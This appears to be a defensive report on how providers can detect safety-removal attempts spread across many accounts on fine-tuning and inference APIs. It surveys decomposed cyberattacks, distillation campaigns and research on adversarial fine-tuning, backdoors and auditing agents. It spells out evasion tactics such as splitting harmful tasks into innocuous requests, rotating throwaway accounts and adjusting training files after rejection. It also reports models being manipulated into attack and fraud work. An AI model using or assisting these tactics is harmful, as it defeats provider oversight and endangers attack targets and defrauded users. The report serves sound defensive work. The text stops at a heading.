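# Detecting safety-removal attempts spread across many accounts on fine-tuning and inference APIs

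## How safety removal is attempted through many accounts

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop large language models, which write text and computer code on request, and sell access to them over the internet. Business customers mostly connect through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some people want that help anyway, or want a version of the model that never refuses. If one account would draw attention, they can open many and divide the work so that each looks harmless to the provider.

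Safety removal means getting a model to help with what its developer trained it to refuse, either by retraining it or by working around its refusals. The actor is the person or organisation behind the accounts, and a campaign is everything one actor does towards one goal, across any number of accounts. To stop a campaign, a provider first has to infer that several accounts, jobs or requests belong to one actor, which is called linking.

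### The two services

An inference API lets a customer send requests to a model and receive its answers. The model runs on the provider's machines and the customer never holds a copy, so the provider can inspect every request.

A fine-tuning API lets a customer upload a file of examples, typically requests paired with the answers the customer wants, and get a version of the provider's model trained on them. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Google Cloud says its own service adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the model's predictions and the answers in the file. An insurer might use this to train a model to sort claims into the insurer's own categories. The weights stay with the provider here too. *Safety at One Shot* (2026), a paper on repairing models after fine-tuning, describes how the provider does the training, runs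 the finished model on its own servers and delivers the answers through an API. A fine-tuning customer is therefore also an inference customer, and the provider can examine both the training file and what the customer later asks the tuned model.

Fine-tuning and inference APIs both start from a model that has gone through safety training, a late stage of development in which the developer teaches it to decline certain requests and answer the rest. Providers often add separate filters that screen inputs and outputs, but the model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else it learned, so further training can change it.

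### Retraining a model until it stops refusing

A 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported that fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples led ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, two major models of the time, to answer most harmful prompts. Those models are long out of date, but more recent work supports the brief's other finding, that fine-tuning on several popular datasets with nothing harmful in them also made models answer significantly more harmful requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found in its own tests that purely benign samples could damage a model's safety training. It also found that an attack's success depends heavily on which model it targets and does not simply rise or fall with the model's size.

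Li and colleagues call a general loss of safety training "safety alignment drift" and distinguish it from a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a request contains some trigger. A provider that tests a tuned model with a few harmful questions before releasing it to the customer may detect drift but will probably miss a backdoor.

An honest customer can accidentally stop a model from refusing by fine-tuning it on benign data, so a loss of refusals does not prove bad intent. A clean-looking training file does not prove good intent either, because a collection of samples can be harmful even when no single sample is. Developers have added checks to their fine-tuning services since 2024, but *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, by Davies, Winsor and colleagues, shows that "pointwise" detection, which looks for individual harmful training examples or requests,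 has limits that better filters will not remove. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still listed the reliable detection of disguised harmful training data as an open problem for fine-tuning APIs.

All of that applies to an actor with a single account. More accounts give the actor more tries. If a file is rejected, the actor loses one account but can submit the next file from another with a clean record, and only one file needs to get through. More accounts do not make the retraining stronger, because each job produces its own model and what one account's model has learned does not carry over to another's.

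### Dividing a task into acceptable parts

In a decomposed request, the actor splits a harmful task into parts that each look acceptable, then combines the answers somewhere the provider cannot see. This does not change the model itself.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used a small number of ChatGPT accounts to seek malicious software. The model refused the direct requests, so the operator asked for building blocks and then, OpenAI believes, assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI commented that some of the code was not inherently malicious unless somebody used it maliciously outside the platform. Such attempts are hard to stop mainly because nearly every part of the task has a matched benign request, meaning an ordinary customer's request for the same thing, and a filter strict enough to block the operator would block that customer too.

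The case was not unusual. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that, in the cyber operations the company had disrupted by October 2025, the models consistently refused outright malicious requests and the observed misuse generally consisted of otherwise innocuous ones. Better refusals had pushed the misuse toward requests that the models do not refuse.

Judging a whole account instead of a single request helps only if the account holds enough of the task. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking actor who developed Windows malware through ChatGPT. The actor used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it and opened the next, so no account built up a history to judge. OpenAI still caught the operation, in what looked like its early stages, and credits a "scaled cyber abuse detection process" that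 it does not describe further. Spreading work over accounts therefore makes detection harder but does not rule it out. Detection was probably also easier because the subject was malware, where even a fragment can look suspicious to a specialist.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known decomposed attack, a larger operation detected in mid-September 2025 against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The group had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that split each attack into discrete technical tasks. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the operators told the model that they worked for security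 firms and were testing defences. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group's software tracked each attack's progress and combined the results from separate sessions, so the model never received the overall plan.

Anthropic eventually noticed because the activity went on for so long, and at its peak it involved thousands of requests, several per second. The company then took ten days to map the full extent, banning accounts as it identified them. It has not said how many accounts there were, so the case is strong evidence that decomposition works on a capable model but weak evidence about spreading the work across accounts. An attacker working at a hundredth of the speed would have given Anthropic much less to notice.

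Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial fraud in which a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to pose as the human matches. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 invented personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. As in the cybersecurity cases, no single exchange revealed the deception or the money made from it. The studio had reached the model through what Anthropic calls a fleet of throwaway organisations, though Anthropic again does not say how many.

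### The distillation campaigns

Distillation is the best-documented abuse of AI services through many accounts, and the only one for which providers have published the number of accounts involved. It means training a less capable model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but doing it covertly with a competitor's model copies that model's abilities without permission. Distillation is not itself safety removal, because the provider's model still refuses everything it refused before. However, Anthropic argues that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so distillation can produce a model without them. This is plausible, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter.

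The first large disclosure was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: MiniMax with over 13 million, Moonshot AI with over 3.4 million and DeepSeek with over 150,000. The labs bought much of their access from proxy services, which resell it from large pools of accounts and replace each account that the provider bans. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic's example prompt was an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned insights. Thousands of honest customers might write the same prompt, but the distillation was recognizable because variations arrived tens of thousands of times across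 hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

In June came a bigger case. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter from Anthropic to two US senators. The letter put a campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, between 22 April and 5 June. By September the company's count had grown again. The misuse report that describes the dating apps also covers distillation by seven Chinese labs, with over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July, over 23 million by Moonshot in the same months, over 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July and over 3.4 million by Zhipu in 17 days of June and July. (The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap in time, so they should not be added together.)

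OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, reports that the campaign's operators were trying to obtain protected reasoning, the model's internal working on a task, which the provider withholds from the final answer. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes low-level activity from 1 July, then 16,000 prompts fitting a similar pattern from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

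Dividing these totals by the number of accounts and days gives a rough estimate of each account's daily activity. The last column below assumes that every account was active every day, which is surely not exactly true.

| Campaign and period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day | Disclosed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 26 | Freifeld |
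| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million a day | over 3,500 | about 850 | Anthropic |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot, ten days in 2026 | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 | Anthropic |
| Unnamed operators and Moonshot, 24 and 25 July 2026 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | Johnson |

The request rates per account differ by a factor of more than 400. A simple limit on requests per account would have caught some of the activity at the highest rate. At the lowest rate, each account sent fewer requests than a person who uses a chatbot to write emails, so any limit strict enough to catch it would have been too strict for honest customers.

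Anthropic found that Moonshot had been silently forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, presenting Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model, and keeping at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers had real tasks, so most of the content was genuine and a content filter would have had little to detect.

One account can also serve several actors, and some of a proxy's customers may have no bad purpose. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool, and some of the accounts turned out to carry requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well. Attackers can also take over an existing customer's access. In a separate criminal case in the same report, attackers stole a company's API key, the password its software uses to identify itself to the provider, and used it for about three weeks, during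 which their requests appeared to come from an established customer.

Even a provider that links related accounts perfectly sees only part of the activity. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, states that the companies deliberately spread their operations over several providers, platforms and routes so that no one can detect them from any single point. Some of the routes go through aggregators, which are firms that forward requests to many models and remove details about the user.

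How far the figures can be trusted depends on what they are used for. The totals are the providers' own counts of what they detected, and the providers are accusing competitors. Anthropic at least named the kinds of evidence behind its February attributions, such as matching network addresses and payment methods. Johnson points out that OpenAI's post offers no technical evidence for its claim that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, and OpenAI itself is unsure whether all of the activity is related. But the disclosures all describe thousands of accounts acting together, which matters more to someone designing a detector than which company was responsible.

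Distillation is clearly a poor guide to safety removal in one respect, which is volume. Training a model takes an enormous number of answers, so a distillation campaign generates heavy traffic in total even when each account sends little, and Anthropic's list of the hallmarks of these campaigns begins with massive volume. A decomposed request may need only a few dozen answers. The record of distillation also contains only campaigns that somebody caught. It shows that actors can obtain and run thousands of accounts, and that banning them one at a time does not stop a determined organisation, but it does not show how often a small, patient campaign goes unnoticed.

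As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of fine-tuning abuse spread across several accounts. The published examples of safety removal through a fine-tuning API are demonstrations by researchers, and fine-tuning is not among the seven areas of harm covered in Anthropic's September report. Perhaps nobody has tried such abuse on any scale. Providers may also have seen it without disclosing it, or it may have happened and been mistaken for ordinary business. The state of the market makes it more likely than it would have been in 2024 that nobody has tried it on any scale.

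### Where fine-tuning is still on offer

OpenAI, which did much to popularise fine-tuning as a service, is closing its own service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never run fine-tuning have been unable to start since 7 May 2026. On 2 July, OpenAI also shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model; for the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, that date was 23 October 2026. In its notice, OpenAI does not present the closure as a safety measure. A customer who quoted the company's email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on its developer forum, guessed that the motive was to save money.

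Under OpenAI's May rule, newly opened accounts cannot be used for fine-tuning. This most affects campaigns that use many accounts, because an actor would need accounts that already had a fine-tuning history, which in practice means buying or stealing them.

Other providers still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and according to a schedule updated in February (Microsoft, 2026), it will keep training available for GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and o4-mini until the base models retire. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it promised existing customers training only until about the end of September 2026. Tuned models remain available after training ends, for another year in the case of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

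Google offers supervised fine-tuning on its Gemini models, but sources differ on which ones. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), a news site's summary of Google's documentation from June, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 2.5 Pro and Flash series. A customer who posted *Allowlist request* on Google's developer forum saw only the 2.5 models on offer and understood 3.1 to be in a restricted preview. The 2.5 series seems to be generally available, while access to newer models seems to depend on the customer. In January 2026, *Safety at One Shot* also listed Anthropic as a provider of fine-tuning APIs.

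Google also offers fine-tuning for other developers' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, as described in Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. These models are open-weight, meaning their weights are published, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and retrain them without an API, an account or any monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, whether by fine-tuning or by deleting the code that enforces them.

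The availability of open-weight models limits what any provider's detection can achieve. An actor whose needs an open-weight model can meet has little reason to risk using a monitored service, and API detectors cannot observe what that actor does elsewhere. Detection is worth a good deal in dangerous fields where closed models can do much more than open ones, but catching one more fine-tuning job changes little where open models have caught up. Inference APIs differ in that their customers need no hardware of their own and no skill in training models, so people who lack both will keep trying to get around refusals whatever models are available for download.

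### An invented provider

Real providers publish few of the figures on which detection depends, such as how many jobs their filters reject or how many requests a typical account sends, so the example here is an invented provider with 1 million accounts. Together, these accounts send 100 million requests a day to its inference API and submit 10,000 jobs a month to its fine-tuning API. The number of jobs is believable because OpenAI has said that thousands of organisations trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service after it opened in August 2023.

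Two campaigns run on this provider. In campaign A, attackers submit 40 fine-tuning jobs, one from each of 40 accounts, to get a version of the model that no longer refuses. In campaign B, attackers seek help with a harmful task by splitting it into smaller requests, which they send from 500 accounts, with each account sending 10 a day.

If Campaign A's jobs all fall within one month, they make up 0.4 percent of that month's total. Suppose the provider checks each job separately with a detector that has 95 percent recall, meaning it catches 95 percent of real misuse. On average, it stops 38 of the 40 jobs. If each job is an independent try, the chance that the detector stops all of them is 0.95^40, or about 13 percent, so the actor has about an 87 percent chance of at least one success. With 99 percent recall, the actor's chance is still about one in three. Treating the jobs as independent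 is a simplification, because jobs from one actor will resemble each other and tend to pass or fail together, which lowers the actor's chances. An actor who learns from each rejection has better chances.

The 38 rejections would be strong evidence of wrongdoing if they were all on one account, but when each is on a different account, they look like chance errors. Every check has a false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. At a rate of 1 percent, the month's 9,960 honest jobs would produce about 100 rejections. The provider would then see about 138 accounts with one rejected file each, and could not tell from that count that 38 of them are connected.

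Campaign B is even smaller relative to its provider. Its 5,000 requests a day are one in every 20,000 the provider receives, and its accounts are one in every 2,000. Each account averages 10 requests a day, a tenth of the provider's average but more than the accounts in the July case at OpenAI. Over thirty days the campaign sends 150,000 requests, about as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026.

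## Scoring a single fine-tuning job

A provider can check a fine-tuning job for safety removal at three points: when the customer uploads the examples, when training finishes, and while the customer uses the tuned model. Each check can produce a score, and the provider blocks the job if the score passes a threshold. Scores below the threshold are worth keeping because the provider can later compare them across jobs.

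### Checking the uploaded examples

When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it ran the training data through its Moderation API, a classifier that scores text for harms such as violence and hate, and through a second moderation system built on GPT-4. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar step for the OpenAI models on Azure. If the training file contains violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content above a set severity, the job fails before training starts. The customer pays nothing and receives a message naming the categories detected.

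The classifiers are better at some categories than others. OpenAI rates its newer moderation model by a measure called AUPRC, which summarises how well a classifier catches bad text without flagging harmless text, with 1 as a perfect score. The model reaches 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.747 for advice on illicit acts, which is closer to what someone removing safeguards usually wants. (AUPRC also depends on how common each kind of text is in the test data, so the ranking is rough.)

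Some honest customers need harmful examples in their training data. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes how Azure refused an organisation's training file for a classifier on grounds of violence, with a count of 70 in the error message. Ayala said the classifier needed those examples. Customers can also break a rule by accident. wguo6358, in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, complained that OpenAI was rejecting most of a set of industrial photographs, then realised that some showed people's faces, which the rules forbid. Another customer in the thread had only about 100 of 22,000 images rejected.

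The more serious weakness is that some harmful datasets contain no example that looks harmful on its own. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran OpenAI's moderation model over the datasets for eight published attacks and found that most had no flagged examples. In the two with the most flags, the flagged examples came from HelpSteer, a harmless public dataset in which the moderation model flags 10.75 percent of examples. For one of those two, the researchers had mixed a few adversarial examples into the HelpSteer data, and the moderation model flagged none of the adversarial examples. A provider that ranked these files by their share of flagged examples would have investigated HelpSteer before most of the attacks.

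### Testing the trained model

After training, the provider can test how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists 13 safety categories, including illicit advice, self-harm instructions, propaganda and sensitive data. Each has its own pass threshold, which the guide does not give. If too many test examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and blocks the model if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate in any of its four categories.

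A customer's log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* records one job on GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI validated the files in seven seconds, trained the model in about 47 minutes, and then began evaluating it against the usage policies. One evaluation, apparently the third version of a refusal test, hit an internal error on all three attempts, and OpenAI marked the job as failed. Nothing in the log suggests a policy violation, but anyone counting failed jobs as evidence of misuse would have included this one.

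Telling customers why their job failed helps both honest customers and attackers. OpenAI's guide suggests using the results to decide which categories need more training data. This is sensible advice for an insurer whose model has accidentally stopped refusing, but an actor running campaign A at the invented provider could use the same report to adjust the next file and submit it from the next account.

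In the thread about the rejected photographs, an OpenAI staff member explained that the company had at first kept its error messages vague to prevent abuse and was now making them more specific. Customers had been unable to tell from the vague messages whether an image had broken a rule or failed to download. Naming the failed category but keeping the numerical score private is probably a reasonable compromise, because it tells honest customers what to fix and makes it harder for an attacker to measure small improvements.

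A fixed set of test questions can also miss backdoors and similar attacks. Egler and colleagues trained their eight adversarial models through OpenAI's API, and all eight got past the existing defences. They included only attacks they had confirmed to work, so the result does not show how often OpenAI's checks succeed, but it does show that determined customers could get past them in 2025.

### An agent that audits the job

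Egler and colleagues wanted a check that could adapt its questions to the training file. They built an auditing agent, a language model that investigates a job over many steps and then gives it a risk score. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and had six tools:

- reading individual training examples, one line at a time;
- requesting summaries of the whole file, which a cheaper model writes in chunks of 100 examples;
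- sending the same request to the original and tuned models and comparing the answers;
- running a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests;
- running that benchmark with the requests adapted to a pattern in the training data;
- writing and running Python code.

The agent could use these in any order and any number of times. If the file contained a suspicious pattern, it could write requests that followed the pattern and see whether only the tuned model answered them. At the end, it gave a score from 0 to 10, where 0 to 2 meant minimal risk and 9 or 10 meant severe and systematic safety failures.

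The researchers tested the agent on 13 fine-tuned models, the eight adversarial ones and five benign ones. Training data for the benign models included a general instruction dataset, HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure computer code written for teaching. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones per set. The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits across all the variations.

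With every tool available and a threshold of 9, the agent caught 56.2 percent of adversarial jobs at a 1 percent false positive rate. Reading training examples alone caught 23.1 percent at the same false positive rate, and using the standard benchmark alone caught 19.4 percent.

| What the agent could use | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
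| Training examples only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training examples and both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus file summaries | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus Python (all tools) | 56.2% | 60.1% |

In the fifth row, removing one tool, Python, appears to reduce detection from 56.2 to 4.2 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate, but the two sets of tools perform almost equally at a 5 percent rate. With only 100 benign audits, a 1 percent rate means a single false alarm, so one or two unusually high scores for benign models can change the whole column. If the threshold for the full set of tools is raised enough to remove that false alarm, detection falls to 6.2 percent.

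The 1 percent figure is weaker still because the 100 audits covered only five benign models. Even 100 independent audits with one false alarm would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 5 percent, and repeated audits of the same model are not independent. If the study had included a sixth benign model that always scored 9 or 10, the false positive rate would have been 21 out of 120, or 17.5 percent. A real provider's customers bring far more than five kinds of data, so this study doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly flag their models.

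Some of the high scores for benign models were partly justified. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent or useful. The agent also gave the protein model high scores because it mistook the training data for false medical information. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get a benign model to misbehave too. A better auditor may therefore need a stricter definition of what counts as a harmful job.

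The researchers had ten agents audit each job using only the training examples and the two models, then gave their reports to another agent, which investigated further and set the final score. This method caught 49.4 percent of adversarial jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6 percent for a single agent with the same tools.

Auditing a job costs little compared with running it. A single audit with those simpler tools took about 24 turns and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. The full set of tools costs more, so auditing 10,000 jobs a month at the invented provider would cost at least $10,000 a month. If the published rates held there, the agent would catch 22 or 23 of campaign A's 40 jobs, miss the other 17 or 18, and flag about 100 honest ones. That is useful for deciding which jobs a person should look at, but far too inaccurate for automatic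 bans.

Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and current ones would probably find more. The researchers could not use Claude Opus 4, the strongest model of the time, because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material that an auditor has to handle. A provider may need to run its auditor without some of those safeguards. A customer could also write the text they supply to mislead the auditor. The researchers' attempts to distract the auditor failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

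### Looking inside the model

The provider has the weights of both the original and the tuned model, so it can also compare their hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model processes a request. Training that changes how a model treats harmful requests may change its hidden states before its answers visibly change.

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, builds a detector on this idea. It sends the same 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through both models and subtracts one hidden state from the other at a middle layer. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break hidden states into simpler features, then splits up the difference. CANARY removes the features that mostly reflect writing style and measures the size of what remains:

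S(x) = ‖Δĥ(x)‖²

Here x is a prompt and Δĥ(x) is the filtered difference between the two hidden states. The detector averages S over the prompts and flags the tuned model if that average is more than two standard deviations above the mean for clean fine-tuning jobs. It needs no labelled harmful examples and does not have to generate text.

Parekh tested CANARY by mixing harmful medical advice into harmless medical data, with the harmful advice making up 1 to 20 percent of the file. Results are given as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contaminated case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the main test model, CANARY scored 1.000 at every level of contamination. A comparison method that looked for harmful answers detected nothing below 7.5 percent contamination. CANARY scored about 0.5 when the model was fine-tuned on a harmless legal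 persona or on random text, so it was not just reacting to any change in the model.

Detection was weaker on one of the other three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, which reached only about 0.82. It was also weaker in tests with low-rank adapters, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Those scores ranged from about 0.82 to 0.86. The provider of a fine-tuning API normally decides whether to train adapters, but a provider that uses them to save money would have to accept weaker detection or find a better method.

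A more serious limitation is that all four models had between 0.5 and 2 billion parameters. Parekh calls testing on models of at least 70 billion the most consequential open problem. The harmful examples also all came from one subject. Rewriting them in harmless-sounding clinical language did not lower CANARY's score, but the advice itself was still harmful, so the experiments provide little evidence of whether CANARY can detect datasets in which no single example is harmful. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share of harmful data is hard to trust because it assumes that the score rises in proportion to that share, whereas the measured gap between clean and contaminated models rose only from 3.28 standard deviations at 1 percent contamination to 3.67 at 20 percent.

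A newer detector, AMS, measures how clearly a model's hidden states separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones (Messenger, 2026, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*). It uses 16 pairs of requests for each of three concepts and takes 10 to 40 seconds per model. A small separation suggests that safety training is missing. If a trusted original model is available, AMS can also check whether the separation still points in the same direction as in the original.

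Messenger tried AMS on 14 models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, each time setting the thresholds on 13 and testing the one left out. AMS classified ten correctly, or 71 percent. One of the models it missed was a safety-trained Llama fine-tuned to be "uncensored", which complied with nearly all of 20 harmful requests even though its separation and direction both looked intact. AMS did much better on models that had never had safety training and on some with directly edited weights. API customers cannot edit weights and normally start from a safety-trained model, so the uncensored Llama is the case most like theirs. It is only one model, but Messenger concludes that AMS needs behavioural tests alongside it.

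*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tries to identify which task someone has poisoned by planting examples that bias the model's answers. In one experiment with 72 poisoned models, the planted behaviour appeared at least 60 percent of the time in 16 models, and the method named the right task for 15 of those 16. It raised no false alarms on six matched clean models, though six is too few to estimate a false positive rate, as the paper acknowledges. A task name is more helpful than a score alone to someone reviewing a flagged job, because the reviewer can use it to decide what to ask the model next.

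### Monitoring the tuned model in use

The last check continues for as long as the customer uses the model. When OpenAI introduced fine-tuning for GPT-4o, it said that it continuously ran automated safety evaluations on tuned models and monitored their use. Repeating the evaluations lets a provider apply a new test to models that passed an older one.

Monitoring can also catch a backdoor that every earlier test missed, because the customer has to send the hidden trigger to the provider to use it. Each request names the tuned model, so the provider can trace a suspicious exchange back to the job and its training file. But the customer may already have some harmful answers by then, and monitoring may miss disguised requests if they look as ordinary as the training data did.

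Some evidence supports using all three checks together. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. The defences they tested included methods that repair a model or change how it trains, so the finding supports layered detection only indirectly.

### What to record for each job

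To compare jobs later, a provider needs to keep the score of every job, including those it allows. Microsoft says that it keeps only the final assessment, deployable or not deployable, and does not store training data for the evaluation. This protects customers' data, but a job that barely passed leaves the same record as one that passed easily. With the auditing agent's threshold of 9, scores of 8 and 1 would both be recorded as "deployable", even though the 8 is a weak signal that the provider could combine with signals from other jobs.

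| Check | Score to keep | Reason to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation of examples | Share flagged in each category | Categories and positions of flagged examples |
| Tests of the trained model | Failure rate in each category | Categories failed, or any technical error |
| Agent's audit | Risk score from 0 to 10 | Summary of the agent's evidence |
| Internal activity | Size of the change from the original | Features or task most affected |
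| Monitoring of use | Share of requests flagged each day | Categories of flagged requests |

Every entry also needs a fingerprint of the training data, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files produce identical codes, whichever account uploads them. The job record that OpenAI already returns to customers includes the organisation, base model, training settings and an ID for the training file, but that ID identifies the upload, so it is little help in recognising the same data when another account uploads it. Finding files that are similar but not identical takes a different kind of fingerprint. The provider has to calculate either kind while it still has the data.

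The record should also name the version of each check, because a change in the provider's tests could otherwise look like a sudden increase in suspicious jobs. A customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* retrained a model on an old dataset with the same settings and random seed, and the new model failed tests that the earlier one had passed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. Another customer, in *Fine-tuning blocked*, complained that a dataset was blocked a month after it had been accepted.

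OpenAI also lets customers start a job from a model they have already tuned. Several small changes can add up to a large one, so the record should name the parent model, and the provider should compare the result with both the parent and the provider's original model. The record should also include the time of each check, because forty borderline jobs within two days deserve a closer look than forty spread over two years, even if the scores are the same.

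## Linking accounts and training datasets

Roughly 138 accounts had a training file rejected in campaign A's month, and 38 of them belong to one actor. To identify those 38, the provider needs evidence that connects them. This evidence can come from the accounts, such as who pays for them and when they are active, and from the training files.

### The Sybil problem

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studied the problem in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store each other's files or check each other's work. Keeping copies of a file on several computers gives little protection if one person secretly runs all of them.

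Douceur proved that a network with no central authority to vouch for identities cannot rule out such attacks, except under unrealistic assumptions. Even if every newcomer had to solve a puzzle that uses up a typical computer's capacity, an attacker with 50 times the capacity of the weakest honest member could still pass as 50 members. If newcomers are tested at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine, so the number of false identities has no limit. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because a large enough set of false identities can vouch for any number of others.

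An API provider is better placed, since it is the central authority for its own accounts and could demand proof of identity. In practice it mostly relies on other companies' checks, such as a bank's decision to issue a card or an email service's decision to issue an address. Douceur warned that apparently unrelated changes elsewhere can undermine systems that depend on such implicit certification. For example, now that some banks let customers create virtual card numbers on demand, a new card number no longer shows that there is a new customer.

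### Evidence that accounts share an actor

Five kinds of signal can connect accounts. The costs below are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Signal | Cost to fake | Honest customers it wrongly joins |
|---|---|---|
| Payment method | Moderate, because every account needs its own working method | Departments of one company, research groups on one university budget, clients of a reseller |
| Device | Low for an actor who mostly uses the API | People sharing a laboratory or library computer |
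| Network address | Low, because connections are cheap to rent | Everyone behind one company's or university's address |
| Sign-up pattern | Low in money, higher in time | A class or a new team that registers on one afternoon |
| Synchronised timing | Slower work, if the provider's limits are tight | Users of one app, firms whose scheduled jobs start at midnight |

Anthropic cites shared payment methods and coordinated timing as signs that DeepSeek was balancing its traffic across accounts. Better-funded operations leave less evidence. According to Anthropic's September report, Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that were paid for with virtual cards, registered with disposable email addresses and connected through residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. These methods weaken payment, sign-up and network evidence.

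A shared network address can be strong evidence that accounts are linked, or almost none, so a provider should give a match less weight when more accounts use the address. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reports that fewer than 100 people logged in to Facebook from most addresses in one day, but more than 100,000 logged in from a few.

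Providers get less device evidence from an API than from a website. Requests come from a program, so the provider sees a person's browser mainly at sign-up and when someone logs in to manage the account. But requests also carry metadata, and people are careless with it. Anthropic used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and to match Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. Providers should look for such mistakes, though they can't count on finding them.

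For sign-ups, *Real-time API abuse prevention for SaaS and AI platforms*, from Stripe, which sells fraud detection, recommends watching the mix of email domains and the time between registration and first use. Honest users tend to explore, while scripts either stop after registering or go straight to one function. However, a developer who already knows the API will also go straight to one function. Stripe measures these patterns over groups of new accounts because one account's behaviour is weak evidence. *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* also classifies an entire cluster of registrations at once, since any single fake account may look real. Moonshot's accounts were of several types and came through several routes, which Anthropic says made them harder to recognise as one operation.

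### SynchroTrap

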